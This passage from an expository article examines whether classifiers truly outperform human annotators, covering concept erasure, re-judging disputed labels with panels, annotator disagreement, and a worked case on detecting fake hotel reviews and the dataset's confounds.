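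They then removed some of this information while the models classified texts themselves:

h′ = h − βQQᵀh

Here h is the list of activations for a word, QQᵀh is the part that lies along the emotion directions, and β is the fraction of that part to remove. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They chose β so that both removals changed the activations by as close to the same amount as possible.

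In the smaller model, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy on tweets by only 2.4 points more than removing random directions did. In the larger model, the difference was 1.1 points. On sentences from film reviews, the differences were about 0.6 points and could have been due to chance. So removing information that was nearly enough for a probe to classify the tweets made little difference to the models' own answers.

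The models may use emotion more than this result suggests. Khan and colleagues may have removed only part of the emotional information when they matched the size of the two changes. They also intervened at a single layer, and the models may have carried the same information by another route.

Concept erasure aims to remove a concept more thoroughly. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, alters the activations so that no linear classifier can recover the concept from them. Ravuru and Srivastava used it to erase the cues that UNMASK had found BERT using on MNLI, and BERT's accuracy there fell by about 15 points.

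Much of BERT's 15-point loss probably came from erasing information that the task needs, such as whether a sentence is negated, rather than from the loss of shortcuts. When the researchers instead retrained BERT to rely less on the same cues, its MNLI accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points, and its accuracy on HANS, a test in which word overlap is misleading, rose by 12.6. BERT could therefore rely much less on these cues with little loss of accuracy, although retraining also gave it a chance to learn other ways of answering.

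LEACE had a similar effect on sentiment. Erasing eight cues that BERT had seemed not to use in the editing test lowered its accuracy on IMDb from 92.1% to 72.2%. This fits the idea that BERT relies on evaluative words collectively, even though it can do without any one set of them. But the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of that reliance, because erasing the directions for "excellent" and "terrible" may also remove much of BERT's representation of whether the reviewer liked the film.

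## Judging the disputed items again

Researchers treat the official label as correct when they score a model, and in most tests with partial inputs or challenge sets. But a model's lead over people depends on the items where it gives the official label and the annotators don't. If many of those official labels are wrong, the model gained its lead by reproducing errors. Researchers can check this by asking new people to judge the same items without telling them which answer is official.

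### Setting up the panel

The sample should consist mainly of items where the model matches the official label and the human annotators don't. It should also include some where only the annotators match the label, and some that nobody disputes. Without the undisputed items, the panel would soon notice that every item was a hard case.

The panellists should not have labelled these items before, and they shouldn't see the official label, the model's answer or the earlier annotators' answers. In *They Are Not the Same* (2026), a study of the causes of emotions, three annotators also did not know where each official label had come from, what a language model had suggested, or which kind of batch they were judging.

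Three people are too few to show that readers are evenly divided, because three votes between two labels always produce a majority. With 15 people, researchers can require at least 12 to agree before they count an item as decided. If readers were evenly divided, 12 or more would agree only about 3.5% of the time.

The panel's verdict can go three ways, and each has a likely explanation and a less obvious one:

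| The panel | Likely explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the model | The model does the task better than the annotators | The panel has the same shared bias as the people behind the official labels, and the model has learned it |
| Sides with the annotators | The model has learned an artefact or a labelling convention | The official labels contain random errors, and the model matched some of them by luck |
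| Splits | The item has no single answer to be right about | The instructions were unclear |

### An example with 100 items

Suppose a model scores 85% on 10,000 comments and annotators score 75%. The model alone is right on 1,600 comments and the annotators alone on 600, which gives the lead of 10 points. A panel then judges 100 comments of each kind:

| | Panel sides with the model | Panel sides with the annotators | Panel splits |
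|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model matched the official label | 62 | 23 | 15 |
| Only the annotators matched it | 23 | 67 | 10 |

The Wilson interval for 62 out of 100 is 52% to 71%, so the panel supports the model on most comments of the first kind. But the original score counted the model as right on all of them. If we use the panel's verdicts instead, and count the split comments for neither side, the model's lead is

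1,600 × (0.62 − 0.23) − 600 × (0.67 − 0.23) = 360 comments

or 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about 2.8. The model still seems to be better than the annotators, but it has lost almost two thirds of its lead. The remaining comments don't affect this calculation, because with two labels the model and the annotators gave the same answer on all of them.

For a fair result, the panel must judge both kinds of disputed comment: those where the model matched the official label and those where it didn't. Judging only the first kind could only lower the model's score, and judging only the second could only raise it.

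### What panels have found

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) re-examined labels in four datasets on whether a text is consistent with its source. The researchers took 160 items from each dataset and compared the official labels with the combined answer of four language models. Where these differed, two of the researchers, acting as experts, judged the items independently, in random order and without seeing either label, then discussed the items on which they disagreed. The procedure would be the same for toxicity, which is more contested.

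The published percentages imply that the models disagreed with 182 of the 640 labels and that the experts agreed with the models on 84 of those, or 46%. That share ranged from 28% in one dataset to 62% in another. When the models were more than 95% confident, the experts agreed with them over two thirds of the time.

The new labels changed the ranking of nine models. DeBERTa, which the researchers had trained on the original labels, fell from second place to eighth, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 73%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. We would expect this if DeBERTa had learned some of the errors in the original labels. However, the experts judged only items where the language models disagreed with the original label, so every correction moved a label towards the language models' answer, and part of GPT-4's gain comes from this method of selection. Another trained classifier, which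 had first learned from large inference datasets, stayed at 87%, so training on the original labels did not always do harm.

Adding more annotators doesn't help if they judge carelessly. On the disputed items, chance-corrected agreement was 0.49 between the two experts before they discussed their differences, and about zero among crowd workers.

Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on emotion labels in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*. They collected 990 texts for which GPT-4's label differed from the official one and showed both labels to 59 evaluators, in random order and without saying where each came from. The evaluators consistently preferred GPT-4's labels, although GPT-4 had scored no better against the official labels than small models trained on them. A trained classifier can therefore match GPT-4's score by imitating labels that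 readers tend to like less. However, the evaluators were choosing between two labels and might have given a third if they had seen only the text.

When people judge disputed items again, they sometimes clearly favour one side. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 with Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only a choice and its probabilities. In one benchmark, people sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputed items and with Jev on one. These items concern knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so most have a correct answer that a careful person can find.

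For other labels, a panel resolves very little. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team judged 90 items from scientific abstracts, and their agreement was only 0.17. On 42 items where two language models differed, the non-expert favoured one model by 19 to 9 and the professional team favoured the same model by 18 to 13. If there were no real preference, a split at least as uneven as the non-expert's would occur about 9% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the professional team's about 47% of the time.

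A panel can also be consistently wrong. In a test reported in *Cited but Unused* (2026), three people judged whether a language model's answers came from the passages it had been given or from its memory. The majority disagreed with the automatic label on 20 items, and on 18 of these it chose "memory" where the label was "passages". The paper attributes this to people seeing a plainly false answer and assuming the model had made a mistake, even when it had copied a false passage. This explanation supports the paper's own labels, but such a one-sided pattern is hard to explain by carelessness.

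### One hundred judgements per item

A split panel may accurately reflect how people read an item. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) tested this in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* with ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 judgements for each of 4,645 items. They took 3,113 of these from the inference datasets SNLI and MNLI, choosing items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. For the other 1,532, annotators judged which of two events better explains how a short story gets from its beginning to its end.

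Nie and colleagues wanted to record real disagreement, so they could not use agreement between workers to check the quality of the work. Instead, they tested each worker on items with an obvious answer, before the work began and throughout it, and excluded workers who got too many wrong.

The new majority differed from the official label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. One pair consists of a description of a woman wearing headphones on a bench and the claim that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators thought the claim followed from the description, but 93 of the 100 new ones thought it was only possible. On another pair, about whether somebody with a parachute is "falling to safety", the new annotators split exactly 50 to 50.

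To estimate how well people do, the researchers asked another 100 people to judge 200 items from each source. Here are their majority's results on MNLI, beside those of the best model, RoBERTa:

| | Match with the official labels | Match with the majority of the first 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Majority of another 100 people | 66% | 86% |

The model was level with the combined judgement of 100 people on the official labels, but about 22 points behind on the new ones. The gap would be much smaller on the full dataset, because these are the items on which the original vote was closest. However, disputed items often have close votes like these.

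The models were about 90% accurate on the items people agreed on most and about 50% accurate on those they agreed on least, where some models did no better than a simple baseline. The models date from 2020 or earlier, but the same problem applies to newer ones, because the majority answer on low-agreement items is partly a matter of chance. If 52% of all readers prefer one answer and 48% the other, a panel of 100 will give the less popular answer a majority about 31% of the time.

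Judging the disputed items again gives researchers another way to look for artefacts. If readers are evenly divided on an item, its official label depends on which annotators happened to judge it, so a model can't predict the label from the meaning of the text. A model that matches 90% of the official labels on such items must be using other information, such as a labelling convention or a trace of how the dataset was made.

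### Matching the majority but not the division

Suppose 60% of readers would call a comment toxic. A model that assigns "toxic" a probability of 99% gets the same accuracy score as one that assigns it 60%, because accuracy depends only on the most probable label.

Training on majority votes encourages the first kind of model. Suppose the dataset contains many comments that 60% of readers would call toxic. A majority of five annotators will label about 68% of these comments toxic, and a majority of 100 will label about 97% toxic. A model that learns to predict the majority labels will therefore learn a probability of 68% or 97% instead of 60%. A larger panel makes the majority label more reliable, but a model trained on that label alone learns less about how divided people are.

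Models trained on combined labels can still retain some information about how divided the annotators were. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained models on three datasets of offensive or hateful posts, using each post's combined label. The models gave that label a lower probability where annotators had disagreed more, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45.

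Newer models that write out their reasoning don't solve the problem. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) gave seven such models each other's reasoning on ChaosNLI items. On the MNLI items, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy. It explained only about 9% of the variation in how closely the models' probabilities matched the spread of human answers, while the choice of model explained 83%. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning usually ends with an explicit conclusion, which gives a model an answer but no indication of how many people would answer differently.

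The same difference appears with hate speech and emotion. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tried two ways of getting an estimate from a language model. Asking ten times for the most likely label was better for predicting the majority, while asking directly what share of people would choose the label was better for predicting disagreement, with the better result in 95% of comparisons on one measure of disagreement. When a panel splits, it therefore makes more sense to compare the model's probability for a label with the share of the panel that chose it than to mark the model's answer right or wrong.

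### Teaching people what the model learned

If the panel sides with the annotators, the model may have learned a convention that nobody told the annotators about. This may have happened on the emotion dataset where El Assadi and colleagues found that people scored 45.8%. A direct check is to give people what the model had, either the full guidelines or a set of labelled training examples.

Suppose one group of new annotators studies 200 labelled tweets from the emotion dataset, and another reads the same tweets without labels. Both groups then label new tweets. If the first group scores 65% and the second 46%, the first group learned something from the labels that raised its score by 19 points. The second group is needed because practice alone can improve a score.

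The first group may have learned a convention, such as that "strange" means surprise, or noticed an artefact, such as that tweets about concerts are usually joyful. Asking people to write down the rules they used helps to distinguish the two. If their score doesn't rise, the model may be better at the task, or it may rely on patterns too faint to notice in 200 examples. Training a copy of the model on the same 200 tweets would make the comparison fairer, since the original was trained on many thousands, more than anyone can study.

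Some evidence suggests that people improve with feedback. The ChaosNLI workers saw the correct answer whenever they got one of the obvious items wrong, and average accuracy on these items rose to about 92% as they gained experience. Some of that rise probably came from excluding the weakest workers, and items with obvious answers have few conventions to learn. Tutorials that teach people to spot fake reviews are a harder test.

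### Comparing trained and untrained models

Researchers can also compare the trained classifier with a capable model that has never been given the dataset's annotations. Such a model can apply the usual meaning of "surprise" but has not learned how this dataset uses the word. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) made this comparison for 24 published papers, replacing each paper's own model with Jev. They gave Jev the label names and any definitions that were published in the paper and used by its original model.

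Jev matched or beat the original on 12 of 46 test sets and scored lower on the other 34. It did much better against methods that had not learned from the paper's labels, matching all eight of these but only four of the 38 that had. Šuppa and Kopčan assigned a main cause to each of the 34 shortfalls:

| Main cause | Test sets |
|---|---|
| A convention that the label name does not state | 18 |
| A very large set of possible labels | 4 |
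| Probabilities too coarse for the paper's method | 1 |
| Other or unclear | 11 |

One of the 18 is a dataset of hateful posts with the label "Incitement to Violence". Its annotators also used this label for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev took the name literally and gave the label to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the official labels. A new human annotator would probably make the same mistake.

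The figure of 18 is a judgement. A language model drafted the causes, and one of the researchers checked them, keeping the draft's choice in 27 of the 34 cases. In some of the 18, Jev may have had the relevant definition and not used it, since other researchers have found that it sometimes follows a label's name instead of its description. Models from three other companies also scored below the original on all 18 test sets they were run on, so the problem isn't specific to Jev.

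If missing conventions caused the shortfalls, stating them should help. Šuppa and Kopčan had used labelled examples to search for better questions for Jev, and 65 sentences in those questions stated a convention. Adding only these sentences to the original questions raised Jev's score by 2.5 points (interval 0.9 to 4.4). The full set of improved questions, which also used labels to interpret Jev's answers, raised it by 14.4 points. Much of the benefit of labels therefore came from something these sentences did not state.

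Some of that benefit could come from shortcuts such as "referee", which an untrained model couldn't have learned either. A gap between the two models therefore shows that the trained one learned something from the labels, but researchers still have to find out what.

### When a convention belongs to the task

A convention can be a legitimate part of the task if somebody has written it down. A website may have good reasons to treat praise for a violent group as incitement, since its moderators need one policy for both. Once the rule is in the guidelines, annotators can apply it, critics can object to it, and anyone who uses the model knows what its label means. If the rule is left out, readers of the results may think all 150 posts call for violence.

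Even a rule that can be written down is justified only if the people responsible for the label would endorse it. "Comments from the football forum are toxic" is easy to write down, but nobody would accept it as a definition of toxicity. The hashtag rule in the emotion dataset also fails this test if the label is meant to describe the writer's feelings, because a writer can add #strange to a tweet without being surprised.

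When people and an untrained model are both given an accepted rule, their scores may rise to the trained classifier's level. If they do, the classifier's lead came from having learned the rule, and is no reason to think it interprets the posts better than people do.

### Evidence from outside the text

Some disputes can be settled without a vote, because there is evidence about the true label that doesn't depend on anybody's reading of the text. Which contested labels have such evidence depends on how the task defines them:

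| Label | Outside evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The writer is lying | Records, a confession, or an experiment that controlled who lied | Confirmed lies may differ from those that nobody discovered |
| A rumour is false | Later events or an official finding | Some rumours never get an answer |
| The writer felt sad | The writer's own report | Writers can misremember or hide their feelings |
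| A comment drives people out of a discussion | Whether people left after reading it | They may have left for another reason |
| A comment is offensive | Only the reactions of readers | The answer depends on which readers |

For the last label, a panel's judgement is the best available evidence, so the choice of panel is part of the label's definition. For the others, researchers can score both the model and the annotators against the outside evidence. A panel is a poor substitute for that evidence because the same things may mislead both the panel and the original annotators.

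ISEAR, one of the three datasets that Niu and colleagues used, contains people's descriptions of times when they felt one of seven emotions, so its official labels come from the writers. GPT-4 gave the same label as the writer on about three quarters of the texts for which it returned a label. Where the two labels differed, any evaluator who preferred GPT-4's was rejecting what the writer had reported. The evaluator may still have chosen the emotion that most readers would find in the text, but that is a different task from identifying what the writer felt.

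Outside evidence doesn't prevent shortcuts either. If people who describe guilt often write about their parents, "mother" will predict guilt in the dataset, even though every label is true.

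## A worked case: deceptive hotel reviews

Fake hotel reviews are a good case for applying the checks in order because a reviewer either stayed at the hotel or didn't, even though readers of the review can't observe which. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) introduced a set of genuine and invented reviews on which a simple classifier scored almost 90%, while people did little better than guessing. The paper won the Association for Computational Linguistics' ten-year Test of Time Award in 2021, and other researchers still use its reviews.

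### Real guests and paid writers

The reviews cover 20 popular hotels in the Chicago area. The researchers paid 400 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk one dollar each to write the fake ones. Each worker received the name and website of a hotel and had to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, positive review that seemed to come from a guest.

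The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor. From 6,977 reviews of the same hotels, the researchers kept those in English with five stars and at least 150 characters. They also dropped reviews by first-time authors, which they thought more likely to be spam. From the remaining 2,124 they chose 400 about as long as the fakes, giving each hotel 20 reviews of each kind.

Three students then judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They were right about 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of them, and their agreement, measured by a relative of Cohen's kappa, was only 0.11. All three tended to believe what they read, and one of them called just 19 of the 160 reviews fake. The best classifier used counts of words, word pairs and word categories, and was right about 89.8% of reviews of hotels that were not in its training data.

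### Whether the lead is real

The classifier's lead of 28 points over the best judge is too large to be luck, since the 95% interval for that judge's score runs from 54% to 69%. The lead also can't come from averaging out annotators' mistakes, because the labels are based on the source of each review and are independent of both the judges and the classifier.

The comparison is unequal in another way, because the classifier learned from 640 labelled reviews and the students saw none. The students also didn't know that half the reviews were fake, but that probably mattered less, since Ott and colleagues report that judges who knew the proportion did about equally well. So the classifier matches the labels better than untrained readers do, but it had far more opportunity to learn which features of a review go with each label.

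### Two kinds of review out of four

Every fake review in the dataset is by a paid crowd worker, and every genuine one is by a TripAdvisor member. Two of the four possible combinations are therefore missing:

| | Real stay | Invented stay |
|---|---|---|
| Posted on a review site | 400 reviews | None |
| Written by a paid crowd worker | None | 400 reviews |

A classifier that only detected crowd workers' prose would score as well on this data as one that detected invented stays. Other differences also coincide with the label. The genuine reviewers had all written reviews before, while many of the workers may not have. The workers also had the hotel's website and were told to think like its marketing staff. The researchers matched the genuine and fake reviews on hotel, positive tone and length, so those can't explain the score.

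In *UNIDECOR*, Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) brought together 14 English deception datasets and found that few used the same procedure to collect both truthful and deceptive texts.

Most later work uses a larger version with 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews, half of them negative. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports that the genuine negative reviews came from six sites, including Expedia, Priceline and Yelp, and the fake ones again came from Mechanical Turk, so the larger version has the same problem. The fakes are accurately labelled "deceptive", but a high score on that label is not yet evidence that a classifier detects deception.

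### What "Chicago" and "bathroom" could mean

In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a word-count classifier ten times on different parts of the larger dataset and listed the words that were strong cues every time. "Chicago", "luxury", "husband", "vacation" and "experience" pointed to fake reviews. "Bathroom", "floor", "street", "small", "quiet" and "priceline" pointed to genuine ones.

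These words may well reflect how people invent experiences. A guest remembers details like a small bathroom or a noisy street, while someone who was never there has to write about things that need no visit, such as the city, a husband or the reason for the trip. This fits a prediction of reality monitoring, a psychological theory, that memories of real events contain more sensory and spatial detail than invented ones.

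Grammar gives some independent support. Earlier research had found more verbs and pronouns in imaginative writing, and more nouns and prepositions in informative writing. The fake and genuine hotel reviews differed in largely the same way, and a classifier given only part-of-speech frequencies scored 73.0%.

But two findings went against earlier research, in which liars tended to say "I" less and use more negative emotion words. The writers of the fake hotel reviews said "I" more and used fewer negative words. Ott and colleagues suggest that the writers wanted to stress their presence at the hotel, and point out that their task was to write something positive. Both explanations are sensible, but the first came after the result, and under the second, the positive wording comes from the instructions rather than from lying.

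The instructions could explain other cues too. People who imagine working in marketing, with the hotel's website open, may well write "luxury" and give the hotel's full name, including "Chicago". Some of the genuine reviews came from Priceline, so the word "Priceline" may identify that site's customers. Brackets and dollar signs also pointed to genuine reviews, perhaps because experienced reviewers use them more. These are guesses, but they can't be refuted with this dataset, because both accounts predict the same words in the same reviews.

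Which cues are shortcuts also depends on the task. A lack of detail about the room is reasonable evidence if the task is to detect invented stays, but not if it is to detect lying in general, since a dishonest employee may know the rooms well. "Priceline" is hard to defend as a cue for either task. We can't tell whether "Chicago" and "luxury" are shortcuts until somebody separates the effect of the writer's source from that of the review's truth.

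### Models without the labels

In this dataset, a classifier can predict most labels from vocabulary alone. Qu and colleagues' word-count classifier had an F1 score of 0.88. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) report that, on the same test reviews, a similar classifier scored 86.3% and BERT, which also takes account of how the words fit together, scored 90.9%.

Qu and colleagues also tried four language models that had received no labelled reviews. In a second test, they gave the models descriptions of the patterns behind the cue words, such as that genuine reviews mention specific features of the room:

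| Model | Accuracy | Share of fakes found | F1 | Accuracy with the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 48.4% | 0.59 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 36.1% | 0.51 | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 36.3% | 0.50 | 66.0% |
| Nova Pro | 55.1% | 19.4% | 0.30 | 59.6% |

They conclude from the F1 scores that the models without descriptions did no better than random guessing. That is a mistake, because F1 has no fixed chance level. A model that labelled every review fake would have an accuracy of only 50% but an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than that of all four models. Even Nova Pro's accuracy of 55.1% is about four standard errors above chance on 1,600 reviews.

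Like the students, the language models labelled too many reviews as genuine. GPT-5 mini called only about 336 of the 1,600 reviews fake, but it was right about 86% of those. Some of the gap between the language models and the trained classifier may therefore come from different thresholds for calling a review fake, which accuracy or F1 alone does not show.

Training on the labels still gave the classifier an advantage of 20 points or more, and describing the patterns in words recovered only two to five of those points. Newer language models might do better. The result is consistent with a classifier that adds up many weak signs that a review is made up, but also with one that has learned how crowd workers write.

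### Other cities, restaurants and doctors

Reviews from elsewhere can show how far the cues carry. Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, tested a word-count classifier trained on the Chicago hotels on three new sets of reviews, and Qu and colleagues ran a similar test on hotels in three other cities. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, used reviews that the site Yelp had filtered out as suspicious:

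| Test reviews | Origin of the "fake" reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New York hotels | Crowd workers | 79.9% |
| Hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles | Crowd workers | 74.0% |
| Chicago restaurants | Crowd workers | 78.5% |
| Doctors | Crowd workers | 55.0% |
| The same 20 Chicago hotels, on Yelp | Yelp's filter | 53% |

The classifier scored 74% to 80% on reviews of hotels in other cities, so it learned more than facts about Chicago. If people averaged about 57% there, as the students did in Chicago, the classifier would still lead by roughly 17 to 23 points. Qu and colleagues also found that city names were among the strongest signs of a fake review within the other cities. They take such results as evidence that the cue words often reflect real patterns of language rather than random artefacts.

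"Chicago" is unlikely to be a random accident, but it could still be a systematic artefact. In all three cities, crowd workers again wrote the fakes and travellers wrote the genuine reviews, so a habit of crowd workers would carry over just as well as a habit of liars. The researchers' own remedy, replacing words with scores for the broader patterns, gave mixed results. The patterns alone raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.75 but lowered accuracy to 71.7%. Words and patterns together reached 77.9% accuracy, or 19 more correct answers out of 480 than words alone.

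The score fell to 55.0% on doctors because the hotel cues don't apply to them. Not mentioning a bathroom, for example, isn't a sign that a review of a surgeon is fake, and the classifier called many of the genuine reviews fake. Fake reviews of doctors can be detected, since a classifier trained on such reviews scored 74.5%. The fall is evidence against a general sign of deception, but not against the narrower idea that people who invent a hotel stay leave out the details of the room.

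### Fakes by people who know the hotel

Li and colleagues also collected fake reviews from insiders. Fourteen employees of seven hotels each wrote ten positive reviews of their own hotel and ten negative reviews of its biggest local competitor. The negative reviews were short on spatial detail, but the positive ones were not.

This is some of the best evidence about what the words "bathroom" and "floor" indicate. The same people lied both times, but they included these details only when they knew the building. The cue therefore seems to reflect knowledge of the hotel rather than honesty. That supports the idea that the original classifier at least partly detected invention, but it also means a hotel could defeat this cue by having its own staff write the fakes.

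A classifier could distinguish the employees' fake reviews from the crowd workers' with 76% accuracy. It may have used differences in how the two groups lied, but because only 14 employees wrote 20 reviews each, it may also have used features of particular writers or hotels.

Li and colleagues propose exaggerated sentiment and frequent use of "I" as more general signs of deception, since a lack of spatial detail had not proved to be a general sign. However, the employees and crowd workers all wrote at the researchers' request, unlike the real customers, so these signs could come from writing on request rather than deception.

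### What Yelp's labels can settle

The Yelp test is the only one in the table whose fakes did not come from crowd workers. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained and tested the same kind of classifier on Yelp's reviews of popular Chicago hotels, it scored at most 67.6%. A faulty copy of the method is unlikely to explain the drop, because they had first repeated the original experiment and got 88.8%. The classifier trained on the crowd workers' fakes scored about 53% on Yelp and found less than a third of the reviews Yelp had filtered.

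Nobody outside Yelp knows how accurate its labels are, so the Yelp results don't show that the original cues are useless against real fraud. The company keeps its method secret and accepts that the filter catches some genuine reviews. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the filter relies on behaviour, such as posting many reviews in one day, because behaviour predicted its decisions with 86% accuracy. It may therefore label an honest review as fake because the reviewer's behaviour is unusual.

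Random errors by the filter can't explain the whole result. Suppose the classifier were really right about 80% of the Yelp reviews. For its score against Yelp's labels to fall to 53%, 45% of those labels would have to be wrong:

0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.53

With labels that bad, even a perfect classifier would score only 55%, yet a classifier trained on Yelp's own labels reached 67.6%. But the filter's errors may follow a pattern. If it often removes honest reviews by newcomers, a classifier could reach 67.6% partly by recognising how newcomers write. The test is a serious warning against using the original classifier on Yelp, but weak evidence of how well that classifier detects lies.

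### Teaching people the cues

If the classifier's advantage came from the labelled examples, people might catch up by learning from them too. Lai and colleagues tested this with 480 crowd workers, who each judged 20 reviews. Some first read a list of known cues, some studied ten labelled reviews with the important words highlighted, some did both, and a control group had no training.

Training helped a little, but people reached only about 60% accuracy, and two of the 480 beat the classifier on their 20 reviews. Ten examples are far fewer than the 1,280 reviews the classifier learned from, and dozens of small cues are hard to weigh in one's head. In a second experiment, highlighting the cue words in each new review, in one colour for fake and another for genuine, raised accuracy to about 70%.

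Inability is only part of the explanation. Some participants also saw the classifier's answer for each review and were told it was about 86% accurate. They could have matched that score by copying the answers, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the coloured words. Many evidently preferred their own judgement. In interviews, participants couldn't understand why a word like "Chicago" should matter, and one complained of finding no "rhyme or reason" in the cues.

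So the experiment shows that the classifier's cues make little sense to people without an explanation, not that the classifier has a skill people can't learn. Refusing to treat "Chicago" as a sign of lying lowers a person's score on this dataset, but it might be the right decision on another.

### Whether lying leaves a general trace

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) removed the difference in source by giving everyone the same task. Participants wrote arguments for a statement and reported whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true. In two of the three sets of arguments, one German and one English, participants reported their belief before and after writing, in case the writing changed their minds.

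The usual linguistic cues had almost no correlation with deception in any of the three sets. Some cues correlated with deception in other English datasets, but the effects were small and the cues differed between datasets. Classifiers and language models that did well on established datasets were close to chance on the new arguments.

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes probably came largely from artefacts. This is strong evidence against a universal sign of lying in text, but weaker evidence about hotel reviews. Somebody who argues for a claim they don't believe can use the same facts as a believer, but somebody who describes an imaginary room has to invent the details, so invented experiences could leave traces in the text even if insincere arguments don't.

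### The missing experiment

To decide between the two readings, researchers need to fill the empty cells in the table of four kinds of review. Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021), in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, came close to this with smartphones. Phone owners on a crowdsourcing site wrote honest or dishonest reviews of their own phones, and other participants wrote fake reviews of phones they had never owned. The researchers added Amazon reviews from verified buyers, matched as far as possible by phone and rating, and trained a classifier on each comparison:

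| What separates the fake reviews from the genuine ones | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| Honesty and owning the phone | 66.2% | 74.2% |
| Honesty and the source of the review | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| All three | 88.1% | 87–88% |

The last row matches the design of the hotel dataset, and its scores are close to the hotel classifier's 89.8%. Letting the source differ added 27 points for positive reviews and 15 for negative ones. The classifier also separated participants' honest reviews from Amazon reviews almost as well as it separated their dishonest ones. Some of the Amazon reviews may themselves have been fake, but that would hardly explain such a large effect of source.

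Hotel reviews may differ from phone reviews, since a stay offers more to remember and therefore more to get wrong, but the limited evidence is not encouraging for automatic detection. Velutharambath and Klinger describe the Boulder Lies and Truth Corpus, in which crowd workers wrote honest and dishonest reviews of hotels and electronic products. Soldner and colleagues summarise a study of the same design, in which a classifier separated honest reviews from invented ones only moderately well and performed close to chance when the liars knew the product or hotel.

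Both readings are probably partly right, and much of the classifier's lead probably comes from the source of the reviews. If the smartphone results carried over to hotels, a classifier telling real stays from invented ones described by the same kind of writer would score about 66% on positive reviews. Its lead over the students, who averaged 57%, would then be nine points instead of more than 30.

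To test this on the original case, researchers could recruit people who have stayed at the 20 Chicago hotels and pay them on the same terms as the people who wrote the fake reviews. Each person would be randomly assigned to review a real stay or invent one at another of the hotels. New judges would study labelled examples before judging the same reviews as the classifier. The word "Chicago" would be a sign of invention if it were still more common in the invented reviews, but a sign of writing for pay if it were equally common in the honest ones.

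A cheaper check, which needs no new writers, would be to take the classifier trained on the Chicago reviews and test it on honest hotel reviews by crowd workers, such as those in the Boulder corpus. If it labelled most of them fake but still labelled honest travel-site reviews of the same hotels genuine, it would be detecting crowd workers.
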